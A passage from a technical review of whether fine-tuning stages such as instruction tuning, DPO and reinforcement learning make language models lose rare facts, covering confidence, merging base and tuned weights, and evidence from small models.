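| After RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, and confident right answers nearly four times as common. Confidence therefore rose overall, but it also became a poorer guide to accuracy. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so a change in length does not explain the trend. The threshold is a little less strict than it sounds, because a three-token answer with each token at 95 percent has an overall probability of only 86 percent.

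One explanation is the form of the DPO loss, which pushes the model to widen the gap between two answers. This push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep making the model more certain of the preferred answer even when it doesn't know whether either answer is true. But instruction tuning and RLVR also raised confidence, so DPO cannot be the only cause.

Across the tuned models, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, which includes many obscure ones. In 68 percent of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer when the researchers sampled it repeatedly. A method that detects errors by checking whether repeated answers agree worked fairly well on base models, scoring 0.78, but scored only 0.51 on tuned ones, where chance is 0.5.

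Some of the added confidence comes from the chat format. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a tuned model in its chat format, and 108 as a tuned model given just the question. Removing the chat format eliminated about 85 percent of the increase for Llama and about half for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but their counts support that for Mistral at most. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare question lacked.

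Huang and colleagues also looked for the right answer inside the models when they were confidently wrong. Probes of the models' internal states found no trace of it, and in over a third of cases it was not among the fifty most likely tokens. But the right answer was just as hard to find in base models that were confidently wrong, so the models may never have learned these facts.

The paper's accuracy figures contradict each other, so they can't be used to determine whether tuning caused a loss of facts. In the main results, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3 percent before tuning to 45.6 percent after. In a breakdown by benchmark, it rises from 32.1 to 42.8 percent on PopQA and from 48.6 to 62.1 percent on TriviaQA. Both sets of figures are supposed to cover the same questions, but the model's overall accuracy before tuning can't be 55.3 percent if it scored lower than that on both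 benchmarks. The counts of confident errors also vary from table to table, but they rise several-fold after tuning in every table, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

The researchers also repeated DPO on the same preference pairs, and Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 47.6 percent after the first pass to 42.9 percent after the tenth. Accuracy stayed at 47.6 percent when they changed the loss to stop rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses beyond a certain point. Inconsistencies elsewhere in the paper make this result less certain, but it suggests that excessive training caused the drop in accuracy, since a model of the same size kept its accuracy after training on the same pairs. Tülu 3's steady PopQA score suggests that moderate use of DPO need not cause such drops.

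### Making DPO favor true answers

People who compare answers often reward qualities other than truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who prefers a confident, detailed statement that Australia's capital is Sydney to the plain answer "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model toward the false answer.

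F-DPO, a version of DPO, has an AI model label each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one true, F-DPO swaps them. For pairs with one true and one false answer, it also changes the loss to −log σ(*β* × (*m* − *λ*)), where *λ* is a positive constant. The model must then favor the true answer by a much wider gap before the loss becomes small. With *λ* at 100, the value in the main experiments, the push toward the true answer stays at or above half its maximum strength until *m* reaches 100. In ordinary DPO, it is already at half when training begins.

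Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models that had already been through instruction tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge marked as having noticeable factual errors:

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
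| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary DPO increased errors in five of the seven models, though some of the increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. F-DPO produced fewer errors than ordinary DPO in every model, but Gemma 2 2B still made more than it had before either kind of training. The same AI model labeled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to satisfy that judge. The judge's ratings did agree fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.8.

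F-DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers when one is labeled false, while the capped loss that Huang and colleagues tested limits the gap most where the reference model is uncertain. The two could be compatible, since a wide gap does harm mainly when the preferred answer is no truer than the other. Neither experiment measures how many obscure facts the model retains, and a model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims.

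### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tried dozens of settings for each method. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task while its scores on six tests of earlier abilities hardly changed. When supervised fine-tuning improved the new task by a similar amount, those scores fell substantially.

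Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30 percent of the time, correctly in another wording 10 percent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding only correctness can eliminate the wrong answers and keep the two wordings in the same proportion, at 75 and 25 percent, so each becomes 2.5 times as probable. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second wording pushes that wording's probability toward 100 percent, ten times its original value. Such a change is usually measured by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of these factors over the tuned model's answers. Both tuned models are always right, but the KL divergence is log 2.5 = 0.92 for reinforcement learning and log 10 = 2.30 for supervised fine-tuning.

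A version of this measure that averages over the starting model's answers accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 percent, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that weight movement predicts damage only roughly. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change the classifier's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

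Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a method related to DPO but without a reference copy, on right and wrong answers from outside the model. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. They did not test DPO, which may cause less forgetting when the pairs come from the model being trained, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. Developers often include other models' answers too, as Tülu 3's did. Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO does less harm than instruction tuning may therefore not hold for every set of pairs.

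*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly. A theoretical paper, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), shows in a simple linear model that imitating the style of examples can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct. If the same happens in language models, training them on an assistant's manner of writing could make them forget some facts even if the training data contains no unfamiliar ones.

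The advantage has limits. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model became worse at some individual problems during reinforcement learning and did not fully recover. Replaying its earlier successful attempts reduced the losses. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with general tests such as MMLU, not with rare facts. They also do not know whether larger changes in a model's answers do harm through interference, limited capacity or something else. The closest evidence on rare facts is Tülu 3's PopQA score, which changed by no more than 0.2 points during RLVR at any of the three sizes.

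Reinforcement learning can improve recall when that is its purpose. In *Beyond Reasoning*, it raised PopQA scores from 23.5 to 31.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.1 to 27.5 in OLMo 2 7B and from 17.0 to 22.3 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the same improvement, which suggests that the models partly learned to answer in the expected form. On SimpleQA, where the models began at about 4 or 5 percent, reinforcement learning made no clear difference. The training apparently helped the models produce facts they had already stored, but there were few such facts to recover among the hardest questions.

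To learn new facts, a model needs training that contains them. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes a method designed to make models memorize long-tail facts. The method raised accuracy on factual questions from 13 to 38 percent for Qwen3 4B and from 16 to 49 percent for Qwen3 8B. A small model can evidently learn many more rare facts after pretraining, although these scores do not measure any loss of older ones.

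## Whether merging weights restores lost knowledge

A developer who has already tuned a model can try to recover lost facts by averaging its weights with those of the base version, which still has whatever tuning removed. Averaging adds no parameters, so it also helps to test whether a model of a given size has room for both the facts and the new behavior. The same formula applies to every weight:

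merged = (1 − *w*) × base + *w* × tuned

*w* is the tuned model's share of the mixture. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.50 in the tuned model, and *w* is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43. The formula can be rearranged as base + *w* × (tuned − base), so merging keeps a fraction *w* of the change that tuning made.

Applying only part of the weight change from fine-tuning can preserve both the new behavior and an old fact. A model's most likely output is the one with the highest score, and small changes to the weights shift the scores roughly in proportion. The table uses invented numbers for the difference in score between a desired output and its highest-scoring alternative.

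| Desired output | Lead in base model | Lead in tuned model | Comes out ahead when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | +2.0 | −1.0 | Below 0.67 |
| Assistant-style reply | −1.0 | +4.0 | Above 0.20 |
| Rare fact | +0.5 | −2.5 | Below 0.17 |

Any mixture with *w* between 0.20 and 0.67 produces both the well-known fact and the assistant-style reply, while neither parent produces both. No mixture produces both the rare fact and the reply, because the rare fact loses its small lead before the new behavior appears. Merging may therefore help least with rare facts. The rule of proportion is only approximate, and it may fail when tuning has changed the weights a lot.

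### Why the models need a shared starting point

Averaging usually fails for two models trained separately from random weights, even if they have the same design and perform equally well. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), identifies the order of units, the small components that make up each layer, as a main obstacle. Suppose a layer in one model has two units with weights of 3 and −1, and a second model has the same units in the opposite order, with their connections to the next layer swapped to match. The two models compute the same outputs, but averaging them gives both units a weight of 1, so the merged model has neither of the original units.

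Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and mostly leaves the units in the same order, so each weight in the tuned model still corresponds to the same weight in the base. Researchers often find that the loss stays low along the straight line between the weights of two such models, a property known as linear mode connectivity. For separately trained networks, Crisostomi describes methods that reorder the units before averaging.

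Merging can fail even when two models start from the same base. Long training can move a model so far from that base that the merged model performs worse than either original.

### Averages of base and tuned versions

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Yong Lin and colleagues, is an early and much-cited use of weight averaging to counter the loss of abilities. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model toward answers that people prefer. According to Harmon and colleagues, Lin's group averaged the weights of a model from before and after RLHF, which balanced new behavior and old abilities better than the other methods they tried. If the earlier version has already been through instruction tuning, as is usual, averaging can restore only what RLHF removed.

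*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* merges base models with their released tuned versions, which could in principle restore losses from any stage of tuning. The researchers tested the merged models on science questions, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and more emphasis on reasoning. None of these benchmarks tests rare facts.

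The table shows percentages for equal mixtures (*w* = 0.5) of seven pairs. The Llama mixture uses spherical averaging, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The other mixtures use the formula above. Spherical averaging gave them almost the same MMLU-Pro scores as the formula did.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: base | MMLU-Pro: tuned | MMLU-Pro: mixture | IFEval: base | IFEval: tuned | IFEval: mixture |
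|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 22.7 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 20.9 | 58.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 20.9 | 70.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 29.4 | 71.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 73.0 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 44.0 | 19.4 | 77.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 20.3 | 80.6 | 51.8 |

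Six of the seven mixtures beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, though the gain for the smallest model is too small to mean much. Restored knowledge cannot fully explain these gains, because a mixture that only recovered the base model's answers would not outscore the base model. The mixture may combine the base model's knowledge with the tuned model's greater skill at answering questions, or averaging may cancel some of the errors the two models do not share. The researchers say they have no formal theory of why mixtures outperform both parents.

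The equal mixtures lost much of the new behavior gained from tuning. In most pairs, they kept half or less of the improvement on IFEval, and the 1.5-billion-parameter mixture kept none.

A smaller share of base weights can give a better balance between MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores. With *w* at 0.9, Gemma 3 27B scored 49.7 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above its base version, and 78.4 on IFEval, about two points below its tuned version. Gemma 3 12B recovered about 60 percent of what it had lost on MMLU-Pro and also dropped two points on IFEval.

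Some of these gains over the tuned versions may come from how the researchers tested the models. As *w* rises to 0.9, Qwen 2.5 3B's MMLU-Pro score climbs steadily to 37.7, but the tuned version scores only 32.8. Llama's IFEval score rises by a few points at each step, reaching 39 at 0.9, and then jumps to 73 for the tuned version. These sudden changes are suspicious because the weights change by the same amount at every step. A difference in prompt format could cause them, for example if only the tuned versions received the chat template. In that case, the scores may understate how much the tuned versions know and how well the mixtures follow instructions. The comparison with the base versions looks safer because scores change smoothly between them and the nearest mixtures.

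The researchers conclude that merging works better in larger models. The Gemma results support this, since the best mixture beat the tuned version by about 1 point at 4 billion parameters and by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion. The Qwen gains did not increase steadily with size, rising from 1 point at 1.5 billion parameters to 5 at 3 billion, then falling to 3 at 7 billion.

Merging also made the models less overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, the average gap between Gemma 3 12B's confidence and its accuracy was 2 percentage points in the base version, 53 in the tuned version and 27 in an equal mixture of the two. Merging could therefore raise the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in many samples without changing its most likely answer to any of them. A test for lost facts that uses merging should also measure how often the model's most frequent answer is correct.

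#### Amplifying the change

Setting *w* above 1 exaggerates the change that tuning made. When the researchers tried this with Gemma 3 12B, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 39.8 at *w* = 1 to 32.5 at 1.4 and 11.6 at 2, close to the 10 expected from random guessing among ten options. IFEval fell from 77 to 10 over the same range, so the exaggerated change destroyed the new behavior too.

Doubling the change adds no information to the model, because the new weights are calculated from the two sets the researchers already had. Yet it wiped out nearly all the model's ability to answer these questions. Interference from changing the weights can evidently do great damage without displacement by new information. This does not prove that interference also caused the smaller loss at *w* = 1.

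#### Behavior that merging removes

The researchers also tested safety on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 and the base version 43.2, where higher is safer. With *w* at 0.9, the score was 58.2, although the model followed instructions almost as well as before. The change of prompt format suspected above could also account for some of this drop. Even so, a mixture can keep one tuned behavior and lose another, so a high IFEval score alone does not show that it has kept every tuned behavior.

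Every Qwen 2.5 7B mixture scored between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below the base version's 60.3, so the paper's figures do not quite support its statement that no mixture was less safe than the public base model.

### Mixtures that made forgetting worse

Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three pairs of 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. One pair was the base model and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which its developers had trained further on a very large amount of code. The other two paired the instruction-tuned model with OpenThinker and with OpenThinker3, two versions that other developers had trained to reason.

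After correction for guessing, four mixtures with the Coder model lost correct answers on 6 to 14 percent of questions, with only small gains elsewhere. The table's heading gives the base model as the comparison, but the maximum possible losses it lists are those of the Coder model. The OpenThinker3 mixtures did much worse, often repeating words or phrases without giving an answer. The OpenThinker mixtures improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that the reasoning model had answered correctly.

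Harmon and colleagues suggest that these models had moved further apart than those in most successful merges. Their figures offer some support, since spherical averaging caused more forgetting than linear averaging at the same nominal ratio, about 12 percent compared with 6 in one case and 14 percent compared with 9 in another. An arc between two sets of weights hardly differs from a straight line when they point in nearly the same direction, which would explain why the choice of method mattered so little for the chat models. Harmon and colleagues also point out that successful merges in earlier research often combined eight or more models, whereas they combined only two.

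None of their mixtures combined a base model with its ordinary chat version, so their results do not contradict those in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. But that study reports only average scores, so its mixtures may also have lost individual answers, as the OpenThinker mixtures did.

### Merging specialized models with chat models

Developers also use merging to restore instruction following to a model that lost it in specialized training. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), Lyu, Peng and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on medical text, then merged the resulting clinical model with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base.

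| Model | Medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | 69.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Spherical mixture, *w* = 0.4 | 70.4% | – |
| Spherical mixture, *w* = 0.7 | 69.7% | 51.7% |

With the instruction-tuned model's share *w* set to 0.7, the mixture kept 98 percent of that model's IFEval score and did slightly better than either parent on the medical tests. This is a good result for instruction following but weak evidence that merging restores lost facts. The parents' medical scores differ by only half a point, so these tests detect hardly any knowledge that one parent had and the other lacked. The tests are also multiple-choice and mostly cover material that appears in many textbooks.

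These results also strengthen the suspicion about prompt format. In the earlier study, a mixture with the same 70 percent share of instruction-tuned Llama kept only 39 percent of that model's IFEval score. The other parent was different, but the unmixed instruction-tuned model also scored differently, with 73.0 in the earlier study and 52.5 in this one. A 20-point gap for the same model suggests that the two studies tested it in different ways.

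Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, tested knowledge that is probably rarer in pretraining text. They trained Gemma 3 base models on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, tuned them on 40,000 Tajik examples, and merged their weights with those of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Their six question sets cover subjects such as Tajikistan's history, literature and national institutions. The table shows average accuracy.

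| Size | Google's tuned Gemma 3 | Tajik model before merging | 80% Tajik model, 20% Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 50.4% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| 27B | 55.8% | 62.3% | 63.8% |

The mixtures outscored both parents and recovered most of what the Tajik models had lost on the English MMLU. Liashkov and colleagues infer that the two parents' knowledge is largely complementary. This suggests that a 12-billion-parameter model had room for knowledge from both. The evidence is modest because the researchers chose the 80 to 20 ratio using the same questions, which exaggerates the gain. Every question also has only four options, and part of the Tajik average reflects grammar and general knowledge.

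### Facts the base model barely knows

Whether a fact survives merging depends partly on how well the base model knew it. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, studied this in two 3-billion-parameter models using PopQA questions converted to eight-option multiple choice. The Llama 3.2 model answered 1,107 of 1,931 questions correctly. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained a separate LoRA update on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and 639 of these updates made the model answer correctly.

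They then merged each successful update with randomly chosen sets of others, typically 50 at a time, and checked whether the merged model still gave the right answer. Some facts survived in every set and others in none. The best predictor of survival was the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its most probable answer and to the right one. Facts with a small gap, which the base model was already close to getting right, survived more often. The size of the update and the length or difficulty of the Wikipedia text hardly mattered. The most durable facts survived about equally well regardless of which other updates were merged.

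For facts that survived every merge, the base model ranked the right answer lower, on average, than the overall trend would predict. But a second experiment, with 81 language tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, also found that updates survived better on tasks the base model already did well.

Limited capacity cannot explain these losses, because fifty short facts contain at most a few thousand bits and a 3-billion-parameter model can hold billions. The updates must have interfered with one another, or averaging must have made each of them too weak.

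The experiment merges newly taught facts with each other, so it does not directly test whether base weights can restore a fact that tuning removed. It suggests that merging does the most damage to facts with little support in the base model, as in the invented example at the start of this section. Rahamim and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to updates for tasks the base model did badly on. A developer who wanted to protect rare facts could similarly use a larger share of base weights, but would lose more of the tuned behavior.

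### What a successful merge proves about capacity

If a merged model has both the old facts and the new behavior, a model of that size has room for both, however it stores facts. Tuning therefore did not have to remove the facts to add the behavior, which is evidence against displacement as the cause of their loss.

Merging works only if the merged model has both the lost facts and the fine-tuned behavior. An equal mixture that regains some facts but loses half of its instruction following may have regained them only by giving up the behavior. Gemma 3 27B with *w* at 0.9 comes closer to having both, as do the clinical mixture at 0.7 and the Tajik mixtures. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or more, and only the Tajik tests cover much obscure knowledge. The smaller Qwen and Gemma mixtures lost too much of their instruction following to settle the question, unless the prompt format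 caused the loss. Average scores also don't rule out that a mixture recovers common knowledge but loses rare facts in exchange.

Averaging restores facts from the base weights, much as resetting weights did in Ye and colleagues' experiment, so a successful merge does not show that the tuned model still had those facts. Finding out whether a fact survived tuning requires testing the tuned weights alone.

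Khalil and Mourad's 100 places would make a good test. A researcher could mix the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B at nine values of *w*, give each mixture the same unfinished sentences, and check which lost areas return and how well each mixture still behaves as an assistant. The merging itself is quick, since Lyu and colleagues made nine mixtures of an 8-billion-parameter model in only 40 minutes. Running the same test on Gemma 3 4B would cover a small model.

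If one mixture correctly gave nearly all the areas that the base version gives correctly, and also behaved like the tuned version, a lack of capacity could not explain the tuned version's failures. If no mixture did both, that would be much weaker evidence about capacity, because the mixtures all lie on one line between two sets of weights, and a different training method might find weights elsewhere that do both.

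## Evidence from models under four billion parameters

The capacity and interference arguments both imply that tuning should do the most damage in the smallest models, an idea that goes back to some of the first experiments on turning language models into assistants.

### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, tried modest ways of making models helpful, honest and harmless. The benefits grew with model size, and large models performed no worse.

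Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that small models performed worse after such training. Crowdworkers chose the better of two replies, and the researchers used these choices to train models by reinforcement learning, with no separate instruction tuning. They compared tuned and untuned models on seven tests. Five are multiple-choice: MMLU, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and two sets of science questions called ARC. The others are LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA.

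Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy after tuning fell in the small models and rose in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as before tuning, which suggests that tuning had mainly taught them how to answer. Bai and colleagues called the small models' losses severe "alignment taxes" and warned that testing only small models could mislead people about large ones.

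TriviaQA is the only one of the seven tests that requires a model to produce a fact from memory, and the only one on which the large models did not improve. The seven-test average is therefore a poor measure of recall at any model size, and a small model's average could fall a long way without the model losing any facts.

### Whether later small models repeat the pattern

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that were taught Wolof, a language of Senegal. The researchers used instruction tuning, added DPO and merging at the sizes where these helped, and tested every model on the same 63 tasks before and after training. In the table, 0 is the score for random guessing and 1 is the maximum.

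| Qwen3 model | English understanding | Knowledge | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.13 |
| 1.7B | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.59 → 0.49 |
| 8B | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.20 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.57 |
| 14B | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.58 |

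The two smallest models got worse at understanding English and at programming, while the three larger ones improved at both. Learning a new language is also demanding for a small model. At 1 bit per token, the 109 million tokens of training data would take up to 9 percent of what the 0.6-billion-parameter model could store, and 0.4 percent for the largest model. The true figures could be higher because the models predicted Wolof poorly.

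Even so, limited storage doesn't explain the results well. The knowledge score doubled in both of the smallest models, although it includes questions in Wolof, which they could hardly read beforehand. Instruction following and the ability to call software tools fell at every size. Tool calling declined mainly because the models had learned to call tools when they didn't need to, and its score fell from 0.70 to 0.35 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Lecorvé and colleagues chose their training settings on the 8-billion-parameter model and suggest that other sizes may need different ones. The starting models also seem to have been tuned already, since they write out their reasoning, which would make this a second round of tuning.

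*How2Everything* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern on a test of writing instructions for everyday tasks. OLMo 2 1B's score fell from 6.4 to 6.0 after tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family rose from 22.3 to 27.4. The small model's answers also became 19 percent shorter, which may explain the drop.

### PopQA scores for OLMo 2 1B

OLMo 2 1B is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Ai2 tuned it with a variant of the Tülu 3 recipe. The model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, gives these percentages after each stage:

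| Version | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 12.7 | 36.4 | 52.1 | 50.5 |
| After DPO | 12.3 | 39.9 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
| After RLVR | 12.9 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

Instruction following and mathematics improved greatly over the last two stages, while recall of PopQA facts stayed about the same, as it had in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. If Ai2 used all of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 0.4 points. A real loss of up to about 6 percent of the correct answers could therefore go unnoticed, and all the lost answers could be about the most obscure subjects.

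*OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct* gives PopQA scores of 20.1, 19.7 and 19.8 for a mixture-of-experts model after each of the same three training stages. The model uses only 1 billion parameters per token but has 7 billion in total, and the total, rather than the number used per token, predicts how many facts a model stores.

These figures don't cover instruction tuning, the stage most likely to do harm, because the card has no PopQA score for the base model. Other published scores can't replace it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the whole family, lists the base version at 54.7 on "TQA", and the card for the tuned model's family lists 48.7 under the same abbreviation. The first score is for TriviaQA and the second is for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the six-point difference is not evidence of a loss. The MMLU scores, 44.3 for the base version and 40.0 for the final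 one, aren't comparable either because they come from different test suites.

The nearest available PopQA score for the base version is 13.9, from Gottesman and colleagues. Ai2's score for the final model is one point lower, which would mean a loss of 7 percent of the correct answers. But the two teams ran their tests separately, and changing the prompt can easily move a PopQA score by more than a point.

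Scores for finished models don't show the effect of tuning. On Ai2's tests, SmolLM2 1.7B scored 16.4 on PopQA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 15.5 and Gemma 3 1B scored 9.6. Gemma's low score could reflect its tuning, but the model was also pretrained on only 2 trillion tokens, half as many as OLMo 2 1B, and Google Research found that it fails to encode most facts.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that after DPO, OLMo 2 1B's accuracy rose from 36.0 to 40.2 percent on the harder ARC questions but fell from 17.9 to 16.1 percent on LAMBADA. Both tests are on Bai and colleagues' list, though neither measures knowledge of rare facts. The results show how much the apparent loss from fine-tuning depends on the choice of test.

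### What remains of a document read once

The most detailed experiment on how tuning affects rare text in a model this small measured probabilities instead of answers. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before tuning, with 7,814 extra documents inserted. They had paired each document with a similar one and chosen which to insert by coin toss. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's original, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced passages.

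The main results cover 4,832 scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites that were new to the model and that it processed only once. One exposure made each token in these documents about 2 percent more probable on average. The researchers then put both models through Ai2's full tuning recipe and measured how much of this gain remained. The last column gives the chance that an inserted document shows a larger gain than one left out, where 0.5 means no difference.

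| Version | Average gain in log-probability per token | Share of original gain | Chance of ranking an inserted document higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| After RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

The average trace shrank by 30 percent during instruction tuning, then recovered most of that loss during DPO. The researchers had excluded documents that overlapped with the tuning data, so the model did not relearn the remaining ones. A displaced trace could not return without relearning, so the rebound looks like evidence for interference.

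Another possible explanation for the recovery is that DPO tends to make models more confident, which could enlarge every difference in log-probability without restoring any information. The last column fits this explanation better, because it kept falling while the average recovered. The traces also became less similar to the originals, with a correlation between a document's traces before and after tuning of 0.59 after instruction tuning and 0.32 after RLVR. For Wikipedia pages missing from the earlier training data, the chance of ranking an inserted page higher dropped from 0.900 to 0.718. The average may therefore hide considerable losses for individual documents.

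Ordinary training on other text did more damage than tuning. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps had kept at most 21 percent of their peak trace by the end of that training. Any trace that survived until tuning had therefore already been through the more damaging stage, at least if the document appeared early.

These results do not measure recall, because making a token 2 percent more probable falls far short of producing a correct answer. They also come from a model trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on more tokens per parameter, such as Qwen3 0.6B with about 60,000, would lose more.

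### A complete recipe at three billion parameters

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts open models, built a 3-billion-parameter assistant. After pretraining on 11 trillion tokens and further training on long documents, the model went through four steps:

1. Hugging Face trained it on 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, in four passes.
2. Instruction tuning used 1.8 billion tokens from 22 datasets, also in four passes, with the loss computed only on the model's side of each conversation.
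3. Preference tuning used a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimization. For reasoning, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The other pairs came from Tülu 3.
4. The developers averaged several versions from the third step, then mixed the result with an earlier version that handled long documents well, at 90 and 10 percent.

After the third step, scores had improved in mathematics, science, programming, chat and instruction following, but fallen on RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts. The team traced the loss to the reasoning data in the first step and noted that the preference examples were also fairly short. The final mixture recovered the earlier RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and kept its performance on many other tasks.

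This is a better example of successful merging in a small model than the Qwen and Gemma mixtures, which lost much of their instruction following. A model of 3 billion parameters could evidently hold both the new behavior and the ability it had lost. But that ability, using long texts, is a skill rather than factual knowledge, and none of the 12 benchmarks on which Hugging Face ranked the base model tests answering factual questions from memory.

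The recipe also makes the capacity argument more plausible than older instruction sets did. At 1 bit per token, 1.8 billion tokens contain enough information to fill up to 30 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's capacity, and the reasoning data contain almost six times its full capacity. These are upper limits, since the model memorizes only a fraction of the text, but tuning on this scale is no longer a minor change to the model.

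The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence for Liquid AI's models of 0.35 to 2.6 billion parameters. For preference tuning, the company samples five answers per request from the instruction-tuned model and adds the one or two answers from the original dataset. A panel of language models then picks the best and worst answers. Afterward, the company tries five methods of merging models and keeps the best results. The published scores cover only the finished models, and the knowledge scores come from multiple-choice tests.

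Liquid AI also found that small models often fail tests because they can't put their answers in the expected format, so it wrote more forgiving scoring software. Tuning could raise the factual score of a model this small by teaching it the answer format, even as the model lost facts.

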